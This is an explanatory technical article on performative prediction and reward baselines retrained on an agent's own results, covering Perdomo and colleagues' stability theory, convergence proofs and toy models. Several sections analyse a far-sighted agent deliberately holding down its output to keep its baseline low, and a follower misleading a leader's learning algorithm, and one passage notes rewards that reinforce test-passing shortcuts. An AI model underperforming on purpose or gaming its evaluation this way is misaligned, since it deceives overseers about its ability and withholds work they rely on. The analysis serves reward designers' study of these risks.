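# Performative prediction and reward baselines that are retrained on the rewarded agent's own behavior

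## Rewarding an agent for beating a prediction

Reinforcement learning methods train a software agent with numerical feedback, usually a measure of how well the agent did. An expectation-relative reward is the measured result minus a model's prediction of that result. Designers use such rewards because a raw result mixes the agent's contribution with the difficulty of its task. If the designer keeps the prediction current by retraining the model on the agent's own results, the agent's behavior affects the standard used to judge it. This is a case of performative prediction, in which using a predictor changes the data it has to predict. Economists call one consequence the ratchet effect, the loss of effort that follows when good results now raise the target later.

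### Terms from reinforcement learning

An agent interacts with an environment in steps. At each step it observes something about its situation, takes an action and receives a reward, which is a single number. The policy is the rule that maps what the agent has observed to an action, or to a probability for each possible action. An episode is one run of a task from start to end, such as one attempt at a programming problem. In *Reinforcement Learning*, Murphy (2024) contrasts episodic tasks with continual ones, where the interaction can go on forever.

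The agent's goal is to maximize the return, which is the sum of all rewards from now on, rather than just the next reward. In *Reinforcement Learning*, Bista (2026) gives the example of a drone that relays wireless signals and is low on battery. Hovering above a dense crowd of users earns the most reward right now, but flying off to recharge may earn more over the whole mission. A discount factor, written δ here and γ in most textbooks, is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. In Murphy's example, with δ at 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17. At δ = 0, the agent considers only the immediate reward.

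A value function gives the expected return from a given situation under a given policy. The true value function is normally unknown, so the agent learns an estimate of it, and learning runs on prediction errors, the differences between what happened and what the estimate implied. The most common form, according to the review *Reinforcement Learning and its Connections with Neuroscience and Psychology* (2020), is the temporal-difference error:

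error = reward + δ × (estimated value afterwards) − (estimated value before)

Suppose an agent estimates that 10 points remain to be earned. It then collects 2 points and estimates that 9 remain. With δ = 1, the error is 2 + 9 − 10 = +1. Things went one point better than the old estimate implied, so the learning algorithm raises that estimate.

### Why a designer subtracts an expectation

One example is an agent that writes code. Developers check code with unit tests, short programs that run the code on one input and compare the result with the right answer. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) write in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* that training language models on unit-test results has become standard practice, and that one common score is the share of tests a program passes.

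Suppose every task has 20 tests, and a predictor that the designer fitted to earlier attempts predicts 18 passes on an easy task and 5 on a hard one. The agent passes 17 tests on the easy task and 9 on the hard one. Its raw score is much higher on the easy task, but subtracting the predictions gives −1 for the easy task and +4 for the hard one, which is a much better guide to which attempt to reinforce. If tasks are assigned randomly, difficulty also averages out of the raw scores, but only over many episodes. It never averages out when the designer compares two agents that work on different mixes of tasks.

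The subtraction can also remove luck that is common to everyone. If an overloaded server makes two tests time out for every program that runs that day, a predictor with access to the server's load, or to other programs' results from the same day, will lower its prediction by about two, but a prediction made the night before will not account for the overload. In general, the subtraction removes the effects of whatever the predictor's inputs carry information about. The designer wants to remove the effects of task difficulty and server trouble, because the agent caused neither. But the agent's past results also carry information about its skill and effort, so if the predictor uses those results as an input, the subtraction will remove the effects of skill and effort too.

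A baseline also does not fix a bad measure of the outcome, because the flaw remains whatever prediction is subtracted. Li and colleagues compared rewarding the share of tests passed with rewarding only programs that pass every test, across three base models and two training algorithms. The finer-grained reward did not reliably improve final performance, partly because it reinforced shortcuts that pass many tests without coming close to a correct program.

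### Two uses of a baseline

The designer subtracts a baseline, b, from the measured outcome, y. Two kinds of system use the difference y − b. Their code looks nearly identical, but they behave very differently.

In the first case, the baseline is a training aid. Policy-gradient methods, which include the standard algorithms for training language models by reinforcement learning, sample an action and make it more likely in proportion to how far its reward exceeds a baseline. Suppose the model can give two answers to a prompt, with rewards of 9 and 11. Without a baseline, the algorithm pushes up whichever answer it samples, by 9 or by 11, and needs many samples to pick out the small difference between them. With a baseline of 10, it pushes the worse answer down by 1 and the better answer up by 1, so the direction is right from the first sample. *Shrinking the Variance* (2025) describes the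 baseline as a way to reduce the variance of the gradient estimate, and gives the standard choice as the value function, which is the best predictor of reward under the current policy.

Subtracting a baseline from the reward does not change the agent's goal. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) shows that the expected gradient is unchanged if, for a given prompt, the baseline is independent of the sampled answer. Because probabilities sum to one, a push common to all answers cancels on average. The designer can therefore retrain the baseline as often as the policy improves. *RAGEN-2* (2026) notes that when the baseline equals the average reward for a prompt, reward minus baseline averages exactly zero within that prompt. This does no harm, since the algorithm learns from the differences between answers, and training still increases the expected outcome.

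In the second kind of system the baseline is part of what the agent is paid. The sum that the agent maximizes over time then has the baselines inside it:

- training aid: maximize the expected sum of δᵗ yₜ
- part of the pay: maximize the expected sum of δᵗ (yₜ − bₜ)

If the baselines do not depend on anything the agent does, the second sum differs from the first by a constant, so the same behavior is best for both, provided the agent cannot choose how many times it gets scored. If bₜ depends on earlier outcomes, a good result raises the current reward but lowers later rewards by raising later baselines. An agent with δ = 0 does not care about later rewards, but one with a high δ has a reason to hold its results down.

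Including a baseline in the reward can be useful. Tian and Yang (2026), in *Reward-rate Policy Gradient for Efficient Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, train agents that write machine-learning scripts, some of which take far longer to run than others. They estimate how much reward the agent earns per unit of time from its own past samples, then subtract that rate multiplied by the script's running time from each script's reward. If the rate is 0.05 per minute, a script that scores 0.8 in ten minutes nets 0.3, while one that scores 0.7 in two minutes nets 0.6. The subtraction reverses the ranking, as intended, because the goal is reward per unit of time. On a benchmark of machine-learning tasks, Tian and Yang report results 19.2% better on average than ordinary reinforcement learning with the same time budget. The estimated rate depends on the agent's past behavior, but each training update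 treats the current estimate as a constant and does not reward the agent for lowering later estimates.

Whether a retrained baseline is safe depends first on whether the agent can gain by moving it. A reviewer can check this by tracing the path from an action, through the retraining data, to a later baseline, and then to the quantity that the agent or its training algorithm maximizes. If the path breaks anywhere, the agent gains nothing by moving its baseline. If the path is complete, a small model helps to estimate the size of the gain.

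### A running example

The model is an illustration, and its results are original calculations, not findings from the literature. In each period, an agent chooses an output level a, which lowers its payoff by a²/2. The outcome is y = a + mean-zero noise, and the reward is y − b, where b is a baseline set before the agent acts. The designer may retrain the baseline predictor on the new outcome before the next period.

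Suppose first that b never changes. The agent's average reward, less its cost, is

a − b − a²/2

Raising one outcome by one unit adds one unit to the agent's total discounted reward, before subtracting its cost. This change is called the marginal reward. The marginal cost of output is a, so the agent does best at a = 1, where marginal cost equals marginal reward. The baseline b affects the agent's total reward but not its choice of output. If the designer values each unit of outcome at one, a = 1 also maximizes outcome minus cost, so any output below 1 counts as a loss.

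Now suppose the designer retrains the predictor until it is accurate. If the agent keeps its output at any level a, the baseline settles at a, and the average reward before cost is a − a = 0.

| Output a | Cost | Average reward, b fixed at 0.5 | Less cost | Average reward, b accurate | Less cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 0 | −0.125 | 0 | −0.125 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
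| 1.5 | 1.125 | 1 | −0.125 | 0 | −1.125 |

The agent's best row with the fixed baseline is a = 1. With the accurate baseline, every effort level that the agent could hold forever earns the same reward and only the cost differs, so the best of these levels for the agent is zero.

This comparison leaves out the periods before the predictor catches up, and those periods can change what the agent chooses. If the baseline repeats the previous outcome and there is no noise, an agent that moves permanently from 0.5 to 1 earns a surplus of 0.5 in the first period and nothing afterwards, while its cost is higher by 0.375 in every period. A sufficiently impatient agent would still make the move. How much output remains in the long run therefore depends on how quickly the predictor updates and how heavily the agent weighs later reward.

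The average reward also stops being useful for monitoring. A designer who sees an average near zero cannot tell an agent that works at a = 1 from one that does nothing, so the designer has to look at the outcomes.

### An early formal statement of the problem

In *A Definition of Happiness for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Daswani and Leike (2015) describe the same structure. They define an agent's happiness at a given step as its temporal-difference error, with the agent's own value estimate as the baseline. They set consciousness and experience aside at the outset. When they compared their definition with people's happiness ratings from a smartphone experiment, the result was inconclusive, with a mean correlation of 0.56, against 0.59 for a model that used cumulative reward alone. The mathematics does not depend on the word "happiness" and applies to any score that measures results against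 expectations.

They reject plain reward as the measure because adding the same constant to every reward could make an agent "happier" without limit, even though the agent's problem and its best actions stay the same. Measuring reward against an expectation removes the constant once the agent has learned to expect it.

They then trace a positive score to two sources. Luck is the gap between what happened and the true average. Pessimism is the gap between the true average and what the agent expected. Take a fair die, whose average roll is 3.5, and an agent whose estimate is 3. A roll of six gives a score of 3, of which 2.5 is luck and 0.5 is pessimism. (The same split applies to the part of the score that comes from revised estimates of future reward.)

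For an agent with correct expectations, the average score is zero under every policy and after every history. The proof replaces the estimated value function with the true one. By definition, the true value before a step equals the average immediate reward plus the discounted average of the value afterwards. The score subtracts this value from the actual reward plus the discounted value afterwards, so its average is zero. Correct expectations are not pessimistic, and luck averages out. In the running example, this result appears as the column of zeros under the accurate baseline.

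The result changes if the expectation is based on a better policy than the one the agent follows. Daswani and Leike show that if an agent's estimates are correct for the best possible policy but it follows a different one, its average score is zero or below. A designer who takes the baseline from a stronger performer should expect the same result.

Since the agent cannot control luck, it can raise its score only through pessimism. Daswani and Leike consider an agent that does this by using one constant value estimate for all histories, set below r_min/(1 − δ), the return from receiving the smallest possible reward, r_min, forever. Its score is then positive at every step, whatever happens. But they remark that "this agent would not actually take any sensible actions". An estimate that is the same for every history gives the agent no information about which situations are worth reaching.

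Milder pessimism can also backfire. In one of their examples, the agent can stay where it is for a reward of 0, or take a reward of −1 to move to a state that yields 2 at every later step. An agent that slightly underrates the move never tries it and scores zero indefinitely. If the agent slightly overrates the move, it scores about −1 for moving and then about +2 per step, until its estimates match the rewards and its score falls back to zero.

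Daswani and Leike add that an agent which explicitly maximizes this score is no longer a reinforcement learner. The temporal-difference error normally serves as a signal for correcting estimates, and making it the goal creates a different problem with different solutions, which is the same distinction as the one between the two uses of a baseline. Their setting differs from the running example in a way that matters to a designer. Their agent's value estimate both sets the score and guides its choices, so distorting the estimate directly distorts the behavior. In the running example, the baseline predictor is a separate model, so a baseline stuck far too low would still leave the agent at a = 1, with an inflated score. The agent's output falls in that example only if its own results can move the baseline.

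## Stating the problem as performative prediction: stable and optimal predictors

Retraining makes the agent's later baselines depend on its earlier results. The agent may also work differently when it faces a higher baseline. If it does, the designer is fitting a predictor to data that the predictor helped to produce. The usual theory of machine learning assumes that the choice of predictor doesn't affect the source of the data, so it doesn't define a good fit for this case.

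Economists studied this problem first. The survey *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) traces it to Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that a published economic forecast changes the activity it describes and so undermines itself. In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that a published forecast can still come true. Suppose that forecasts and outcomes both lie between 0 and 1, and that the outcome varies continuously with the forecast. A forecast of 0 leads to an outcome of at least 0, and a forecast of 1 leads to an outcome of at most 1, so at least one forecast must equal the outcome it causes. This proves that such a forecast exists, but it does not show how to find it or whether another forecast would be more useful.

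### The definitions

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021) extended the idea to models that learn from data, in a paper also titled *Performative Prediction*. θ denotes a model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The distribution map, D, assigns to each θ the distribution of data that results from deploying the model with those parameters. In one of their examples, a bank uses a model to predict loan defaults. The bank charges customers more interest if the model rates them high-risk, and the higher payments make default more likely.

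A map has sensitivity ε, or is ε-sensitive, if changing the parameters by one unit never moves the distribution by more than ε. The size of the move is the earth mover's distance between the two distributions, which is the smallest average distance that probability must be shifted to turn one into the other. For instance, if a new model raises every outcome by 0.3, the distribution has moved by 0.3. If ε = 0, deploying a model doesn't affect the data, and the problem is ordinary supervised learning.

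Training also needs a loss, ℓ(z; θ), which measures how badly the model does on a data point z. The performative risk of a model is its expected loss on the data that its own deployment produces:

PR(θ) = expected value of ℓ(z; θ), with z drawn from D(θ)

The parameters appear in both the loss and the distribution in this formula, so Perdomo and colleagues define two kinds of good predictor, and a model can be either kind without being the other. A performatively stable model has the lowest loss of any model on the data that its own deployment produces, so retraining on that data returns the same model. A performatively optimal model has the lowest performative risk, where each model's loss is measured on the data that its own deployment would produce.

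In practice, stability is much easier to check than optimality. A designer can collect data under the current model, fit a new one to them, and see whether the new model does any better. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner point out that optimality has no equivalent check, because data from one deployment do not in general show how a different model would perform after its own deployment.

### A coin that reacts to its forecast

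Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin. Before each toss, the predictor is given a feature X, which is either +1 or −1, and forecasts the chance of heads as 1/2 + θX. The true chance is 1/2 + μX + εθX. The term μX is the coin's ordinary bias, and εθX is the effect of the forecast, which raises the chance of whichever side is forecast as more likely. The loss is the squared difference between the forecast and the result, with heads counted as 1 and tails as 0.

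Take μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.2. If forecasts had no effect on the coin, the best choice would be θ = μ = 0.2. With the effect switched on, data collected under a deployed θ have a slope of μ + εθ, so that is the value retraining returns. A stable predictor must satisfy θ = μ + εθ, which gives θ = μ/(1 − ε) = 0.25. For the optimum, the performative risk works out as

PR(θ) = 1/4 − 2μθ + (1 − 2ε)θ²

and it is lowest at θ = μ/(1 − 2ε) = 0.333.

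| Predictor | θ | Forecast when X = 1 | True chance when X = 1 | Performative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learning, no reaction assumed | 0.2 | 0.700 | 0.740 | 0.1940 |
| Stable | 0.25 | 0.750 | 0.750 | 0.1875 |
| Optimal | 0.333 | 0.833 | 0.767 | 0.1833 |

The stable forecast of 0.75 is exactly right. The optimal forecast is off by almost seven percentage points but has a lower risk. The coin's probability shifts toward the forecast, so an exaggerated forecast makes the coin more lopsided and therefore easier to predict. The error from exaggerating adds 0.0044 to the risk, while the variance of the toss falls by 0.0086.

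### Learning and steering

The optimal predictor gains its advantage by changing the data, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call steering. They contrast it with learning, which means fitting the data as they currently are. If φ is the model now in use and θ is a candidate to replace it, the candidate's performative risk splits into two parts:

PR(θ) = (loss of θ on the current data, D(φ)) + (change in that loss when the data move to D(θ))

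In the coin example, suppose the designer considers switching from the stable predictor to the optimal one. On current data, the switch raises the loss from 0.1875 to 0.1944. Once the coin reacts to the new predictor, the loss falls by 0.0111, to 0.1833. A designer who evaluates candidates only on existing data would therefore reject the better predictor.

Repeated retraining does not search for such gains, since each refit treats the latest data as given. To steer the data, a designer would have to try different predictors, or model how the data change in response to them, and then choose a predictor for its effect. This difference matters for a baseline because outcomes can become more predictable without getting better. If a designer optimizes a baseline predictor for low performative risk, the predictor could achieve it by making the agent's results more uniform, including uniformly poor.

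### How far apart the two predictors can be

Perdomo and colleagues prove that every stable predictor lies within 2L_zε/γ of every optimal one, where L_z is the most the loss can change when a data point moves by one unit. γ measures how sharply the loss curves upward in the parameters, so a model at distance d from the best fit has an expected loss at least γd²/2 higher than the best fit's.

To derive the bound, let d be the distance between the stable and optimal models. On the stable model's data, the optimal model's loss is higher by at least γd²/2. Its performative risk is nonetheless no higher, so the data shift caused by deploying it must lower its loss by at least γd²/2. But the data move by at most εd, which can lower the loss by at most L_zεd. Therefore γd²/2 ≤ L_zεd, and so d ≤ 2L_zε/γ.

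For the coin, γ = 2. If θ can range from 0 to 1, then L_z = 2 and the bound is 0.4. The true distance is 0.083, so the bound is loose, but it excludes some values.

In other cases it excludes nothing. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, construct a problem in which the only stable model has the highest performative risk of all. Deploying θ produces a single data point at εθ, and the loss is −βθz + γθ²/2, where β sets how strongly the loss responds to the data. Substituting z = εθ gives

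PR(θ) = (γ/2 − εβ)θ²

With β = γ = 1, ε = 0.75 and θ between −1 and 1, the performative risk is −0.25θ². It is highest at θ = 0 and lowest at the two ends, where it equals −0.25. Each round of retraining picks the model that best fits the latest data, which multiplies θ by 0.75. A designer who starts at θ = 1, one of the two best models, will therefore move to 0.75, then to 0.56, and converge to 0, the worst model.

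In this example L_z = 1, so the bound on the distance between stable and optimal models is 2 × 1 × 0.75/1 = 1.5. Every permitted model is within 1 of the stable one, so the theorem holds but gives no information. Widening the range does not help, because L_z, and therefore the bound, grows in proportion to the largest permitted θ. The gap in risk also grows, without limit. Miller and colleagues compare a stable model to an echo chamber, where people hear their own views repeated and cannot tell whether those views would hold up elsewhere.

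### The baseline as a deployed predictor

The baseline predictor fits this framework if θ is the baseline and the data are the agent's outcomes. In the running example, θ is the single number b, and D(b) is the distribution of y when the agent faces b. The natural loss is the squared error (y − b)², because the constant with the lowest average squared error is the mean outcome. The calculations for this example in the rest of the section are original unless a source is named.

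Suppose first that the agent ignores future retraining and its reward is y − b. It then chooses a = 1 whatever the baseline is, so D(b) is the same for every b, and ε = 0. Ordinary learning, the stable predictor and the optimal predictor all coincide at b = 1. (This again assumes that the agent cannot opt out, since at b = 1 it loses 0.5 per period on average.)

A predictor that takes the task into account has features, which describe the task, as well as outcomes. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) uses the term outcome performativity for cases where deploying the predictor changes the outcomes but not the features. Most expectation-relative rewards fit this description if the designer assigns the tasks. If the agent can choose its own tasks, the baseline may also change which tasks appear in the training data, for example because the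 agent favors tasks whose baselines are easy to beat.

The sensitivity becomes positive if the designer pays only for beating the baseline. Suppose that the agent receives y − b when this is positive and nothing otherwise, and that the noise is spread evenly between −2 and 2. An extra unit of output now pays off only when the agent beats the baseline, and the chance of that is (a − b + 2)/4. The agent sets its marginal cost, a, equal to this chance, which gives

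a = (2 − b)/3, for b between −1 and 2

A baseline of 0.2 leads to an output of 0.6, and a baseline of 0.8 leads to 0.4. Raising the baseline by one unit shifts all outcomes down by a third of a unit, so ε = 1/3. The only stable baseline is b = 0.5, where the agent also produces 0.5. This is half of what it would produce under the linear reward.

A fixed prize can have a stronger effect. Suppose there is no noise and the agent earns a prize of 0.5 for reaching the baseline b. Output beyond b earns nothing extra, so the agent produces exactly b as long as the cost, b²/2, is no more than the prize. That holds for every b between 0 and 1, so every baseline in this range comes true and is stable. If the designer starts at b = 0.2, the agent produces 0.2, the predictor makes no error, and retraining changes nothing. If the designer starts at 0.9, output stays at 0.9. Above 1, the agent's output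 drops to zero, so the map jumps there and no finite ε describes it. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, notes that thresholds cause the same difficulty in schools, where counselors often give extra attention to students whose predicted probabilities fall below a fixed cutoff.

### An agent that anticipates retraining

Perdomo and colleagues assume that the distribution map has no memory, so the same model produces the same distribution of data whenever it is deployed. This assumption fails for an agent that looks ahead.

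Suppose two designers both set b = 0.5 and give the agent a reward of y − b. The first announces that the baseline will never change, and the agent produces 1. The second announces that each period's baseline will equal the previous period's outcome, so an agent that cares about the next period's reward produces less. The outcomes differ even though b is the same, so no function of b alone can describe this agent.

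The agent responds to the update rule. Under either designer's rule, changing the current baseline from 0.5 to 0.8 would still have no effect on output, because the reward is linear. A reviewer who tested for feedback by varying the baseline but not the retraining schedule would correctly measure ε = 0, but would be wrong to conclude that the loop is harmless.

*Performative Prediction in a Stateful World* (2020), by Brown, Hod and Kalemaj, later added memory to the framework. It lets the data depend on their own past as well as on the current model, since people may take time to learn about a new model and react to it. In the notation of Kehrenberg and colleagues, a transition map takes the deployed model and the previous data distribution and returns the next one. This covers slow adaptation but not foresight. The two designers above could have identical baselines and histories, and their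 agents would still behave differently because they expect different things to happen next.

*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) goes further and lets the data in each round depend in any way on all the models deployed so far. This covers an agent that has worked out the update rule from past updates. But the designer needs to know how the agent would react if the rule changed, and cannot predict that from a description that allows every possible reaction.

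Game theory deals with foresight more directly. In a Stackelberg game, a leader commits to a strategy and a follower responds to it. *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents* (Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues, 2022) studies a leader who has to learn what the follower wants over repeated rounds. A follower that cares about later rounds may choose actions that are worse for it now in order to mislead the leader's learning algorithm and do better later. An agent does the same when it holds down its results to keep its baseline low.

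The designer can still use the framework by changing what θ stands for. If θ describes the whole update rule, including how much weight the predictor gives to new outcomes, then D(θ) is the long-run distribution of outcomes from an agent that knows the rule. Outcomes can be highly sensitive to the update rule even where their sensitivity to the current baseline is zero.

### Why the designer has to look at outcomes as well

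A baseline can pass every test of a good predictor while the agent does very little. If the agent produces a on average, the expected squared error of a constant baseline is

(a − b)² + variance of the noise

Retraining can remove only the first term, which it does by moving b to a, whatever the value of a. In the running example, the second term is the same at every level of output, so a baseline that matches the agent's average output has the lowest possible risk. Such a baseline is both stable and optimal as a predictor. The table applies this to the cases above and adds an agent that anticipates retraining and, for illustration, holds its output at 0.1.

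| Reward and agent | Output a | Baseline after retraining | Squared error beyond noise | Output less cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear reward, ignores retraining | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Paid only for beating the baseline, ignores retraining | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.375 |
| Prize for reaching a baseline that starts at 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.18 |
| Linear reward, anticipates retraining | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.095 |

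Prediction error is the same in all these cases, although the last is worth less than a fifth as much as the first to a designer who values each unit of output at one.

Perdomo gives an example in which two forecasts have equally low error but lead to opposite results. The outcome is 0 or 1, and the chance of a 1 is always within one percentage point of the forecast. It is slightly above the forecast for forecasts up to 0.5 and slightly below it for higher ones. A forecaster that switches at random between 0.5 and a number just above it is stable and almost perfectly calibrated, meaning that its forecasts match the observed frequencies. Yet its squared error is about 0.25, the worst possible in this problem, because outcomes are then coin flips. The optimal forecasts are 0 and 1, each with an error of 0.01. If a 1 means that an agent's program works, these two forecasts have the same performative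 risk, even though programs work 1% of the time under a forecast of 0 and 99% of the time under a forecast of 1.

One could build the outcome into the predictor's loss, but the baseline would then no longer be a prediction of the outcome. Perdomo mentions losses such as −y, which favor models that raise the outcome, and *Performative Power* (2022) notes that the distinction between learning and steering applies to general objectives, not only to predictive accuracy. When the designer rewards the agent only for beating the baseline, output is highest at b = −1 or below, where the agent is certain to beat it and produces 1. But at b = −1 the average outcome exceeds the baseline by 2, so the reward no longer measures how far the agent exceeded what the designer should have expected.

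It is simpler to apply the two criteria separately. The designer can judge the predictor by its error and judge the reward scheme, including the update rule, by the level of the outcomes it produces.

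## Checking whether repeated retraining settles

A designer who refits a baseline every week wants the refits to eventually stop changing it. That can happen only at a stable baseline, and some agents respond in a way that makes a stable baseline impossible. Even when one exists, retraining can lead away from it. The outcome depends mainly on how strongly the agent's results respond to the baseline. Calculations below without a cited source are original.

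### Two ways to retrain

Perdomo and colleagues analyze two procedures. In repeated risk minimization, the designer deploys a model, collects the data that follow, and switches to the model that fits those data best:

θₜ₊₁ = the θ with the lowest expected loss on data from D(θₜ)

Repeated gradient descent makes a smaller change. The gradient is the slope of the loss in the parameters, and the designer moves the model one step downhill on the latest data, with a step size η:

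θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η × (average gradient at θₜ on data from D(θₜ))

For a constant baseline with squared-error loss, repeated risk minimization sets the next baseline to the average of the latest outcomes. Gradient descent moves it only part of the way:

bₜ₊₁ = bₜ + α × (average of the latest outcomes − bₜ)

Here α = 2η is the update rate, the weight that a running-average baseline gives to the newest outcome. A running average is therefore a form of repeated gradient descent, and α = 1 is full retraining.

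### The convergence theorem

The main theorem of Perdomo and colleagues has three assumptions. The distribution map must have a finite sensitivity ε. The loss must be strongly convex, meaning it curves upward in the parameters by at least γ everywhere. The loss must also be jointly smooth, meaning its gradient changes by at most β when either the parameters or a data point moves by one unit. If ε is below γ/β, there is exactly one stable model, and repeated risk minimization converges to it from any starting point.

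To see why, suppose two deployed models are a distance d apart. Their data distributions differ by at most εd, so the gradients of the expected loss differ by at most βεd at any point. Since the gradient changes by at least γ per unit of movement in the parameters, the models that best fit the two distributions are at most (εβ/γ)d apart. If εβ/γ is below 1, refitting is a contraction, meaning it brings any two models closer together. Refitting leaves a stable model unchanged, so each refit multiplies the distance to it by at most εβ/γ.

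The coin that reacts to its forecast has β = γ = 2 and ε = 0.2, so each refit leaves a fifth of the previous error. Starting from the ordinary solution of 0.2, retraining gives 0.24, 0.248 and 0.2496, approaching the stable value of 0.25. The theorem guarantees an error of at most 0.001 after five refits, but three are enough here.

A constant baseline with squared-error loss also has β = γ = 2, so retraining settles if raising the baseline by one unit always moves the average outcome by less than one unit. In the running example with a linear reward and an agent that ignores retraining, outcomes do not respond to the baseline, so one refit is enough. If the designer rewards the same agent only for beating the baseline, ε is 1/3. A baseline that starts at 0.2 then moves to 0.6, 0.467, 0.511 and 0.496, overshooting the stable value of 0.5 by less each time.

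### What happens without each assumption

Perdomo and colleagues show that retraining can fail if any one of the assumptions is missing. In all three of their counterexamples, the data consist of a single value that depends on the deployed θ.

| Missing assumption | Example | Result of retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Strong convexity | Loss proportional to yθ, with θ between −1 and 1 and y = εθ | The model alternates between 1 and −1, however small ε is |
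| Joint smoothness | A loss with a sharp kink, and y = εθ | The model alternates between 2 and −1/(2ε) |
| ε below γ/β | Squared error, and y = 1 + εθ with ε at least 1 | The model grows or falls without limit |

The first two examples fail because a small change in the data can move the best fit a long way. With the linear loss, the best fit is always at one end of the range, and the sign of y decides which end. In the third example, when ε = 1, the agent always delivers one unit more than its baseline, so each refit raises the baseline by one and no baseline ever matches the outcome. When ε = 1.5, a stable baseline exists at −2, but retraining moves away from it.

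For losses that are convex but not strongly convex, Perdomo and colleagues suggest adding a quadratic penalty on the parameters. A penalty can also keep a baseline from diverging, but the baseline then settles at an inaccurate value. Suppose y = 1 + 1.5b and the designer minimizes (y − b)² + b² instead of the squared error alone. Each refit sets the baseline to half the latest outcome. Retraining converges to b = 2, where the agent delivers 4, so the baseline is 2 too low.

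### An agent that gives up

The assumption of finite sensitivity fails if the response has a jump. In an example from Perdomo and colleagues, the outcome is 1 when θ is below one half and 0 otherwise. If θ is the baseline, this describes an agent that delivers 1 when its target looks reachable and gives up when the target is one half or more.

A designer who starts with a baseline of 0 observes an outcome of 1 and raises the baseline to 1. The agent then gives up and the outcome falls to 0, so the next refit lowers the baseline to 0, and the cycle repeats forever. No baseline is stable, because a stable baseline would have to equal the outcome it causes. That outcome is always 0 or 1, and setting the baseline to either value causes the other.

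The performatively optimal baseline is one half, with a squared error of 0.25. This agent gives up when the baseline is exactly one half, so it does no work under the optimal baseline. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* uses the same example, except that the outcome at one half is 1. The optimal baseline and its error stay the same, but the agent now always works at that baseline.

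Partial updates shrink the baseline's swings. After a few rounds, a running average with update rate α alternates between (1 − α)/(2 − α) and 1/(2 − α):

| Update rate α | Baseline alternates between | Agent's output alternates between | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 and 1 | 1 and 0 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 0.444 and 0.556 | 1 and 0 | 0.309 |
| 0.05 | 0.487 and 0.513 | 1 and 0 | 0.263 |

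A chart of the baseline at α = 0.05 would look almost flat, but the agent still gives up every second round. If the agent's response allows no stable baseline, making the updates smaller cannot create one.

Partial updates, which move the baseline a fraction α of the way to its retrained value, do help if the agent's response is steep but continuous. Perdomo and colleagues prove that a stable model exists for any finite ε if the loss is convex and continuous and the parameters lie in a bounded range. Suppose that the agent's output falls steadily from 1 to 0 as the baseline rises from 0.4 to 0.6. A stable baseline exists at 0.5, but ε is 5, and full retraining from 0 still alternates between 0 and 1. With α = 0.2, the baseline goes through 0.2, 0.36, 0.488, 0.502 and 0.4995 and settles at 0.5, though the designer still gets an output of only 0.5 there. Near the stable point, each update multiplies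 the error by 1 − 6α, so the error shrinks for any α below 1/3.

Partial updates help here because full retraining overshoots. They do not help when outcomes rise by more than one unit for each unit of baseline. With y = 1 + 1.5b and α = 0.2, a baseline that starts at 0 moves to 0.2, 0.42 and 0.66 and keeps growing, though more slowly than under full retraining. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues, 2020) proves more generally that repeated gradient descent converges for every ε below γ/β if the step size is small enough. At or above γ/β, there are problems where it fails to converge with any sequence of step sizes.

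### Randomizing over several baselines

A single stable baseline may not exist, so *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* considers choosing at random among several models. Such a mixture is stable if no single model would have had a lower average loss on the data that the mixture produced. An online algorithm updates its model after each observation, and its regret is its total loss minus that of the best single model in hindsight. The main result is that if a designer saves the models from T rounds of an online algorithm and deploys one of them at random each time, the mixture is stable to within regret/T. Many standard algorithms, including gradient descent with suitable step sizes, have regret that grows more slowly than T, so this gap shrinks to zero as T grows. The proof requires no assumption about how the data respond to the model.

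For the agent that gives up, the best fixed baseline in hindsight is one half, with an average error of 0.25. Based on the table above, the running average's error exceeds this by 0.059 at α = 0.2 and by 0.013 at α = 0.05, while the error of full retraining on the latest round exceeds it by 0.75. If a designer refits on all past outcomes instead of the latest ones, the baseline approaches one half and the extra error shrinks to zero. But the agent works only half of the time under any of these schemes.

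Randomizing also avoids a computational obstacle. According to the paper, Anagnostides and colleagues proved in 2026 that finding a single stable model is PPAD-hard when ε is above γ/β, even if the loss is strongly convex and smooth. Nobody knows an efficient general algorithm for the class of problems called PPAD. Above the threshold, a designer may therefore have to settle for a mixture of models, which is stable only in the sense that no fixed model would do better on the data the mixture produces.

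### A credit-scoring simulation

Perdomo and colleagues tested retraining in a simulated credit market. They used records of 18,357 people from a public credit dataset, about 45% of whom had defaulted. To predict default from ten features, they fitted a logistic regression, a standard model for yes-or-no outcomes. Applicants could change three of the features: their use of credit lines, their number of open credit lines and their number of real estate loans. Each applicant gained from a lower predicted risk but incurred a penalty that rose with the square of the change. The best response was to shift these features by ε times the model's weights, so ε set the strength of the reaction.

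Repeated risk minimization converged within a few rounds for small ε and diverged for large ε. Repeated gradient descent followed the same pattern but took longer. Only the runs with ε = 0.01 met the theorem's condition, because the loss had a γ of about 0.05 and a β of at least 2. None of the tested values met the condition that Perdomo and colleagues had proved for gradient descent at the time, so their guarantee did not cover its convergence at small ε.

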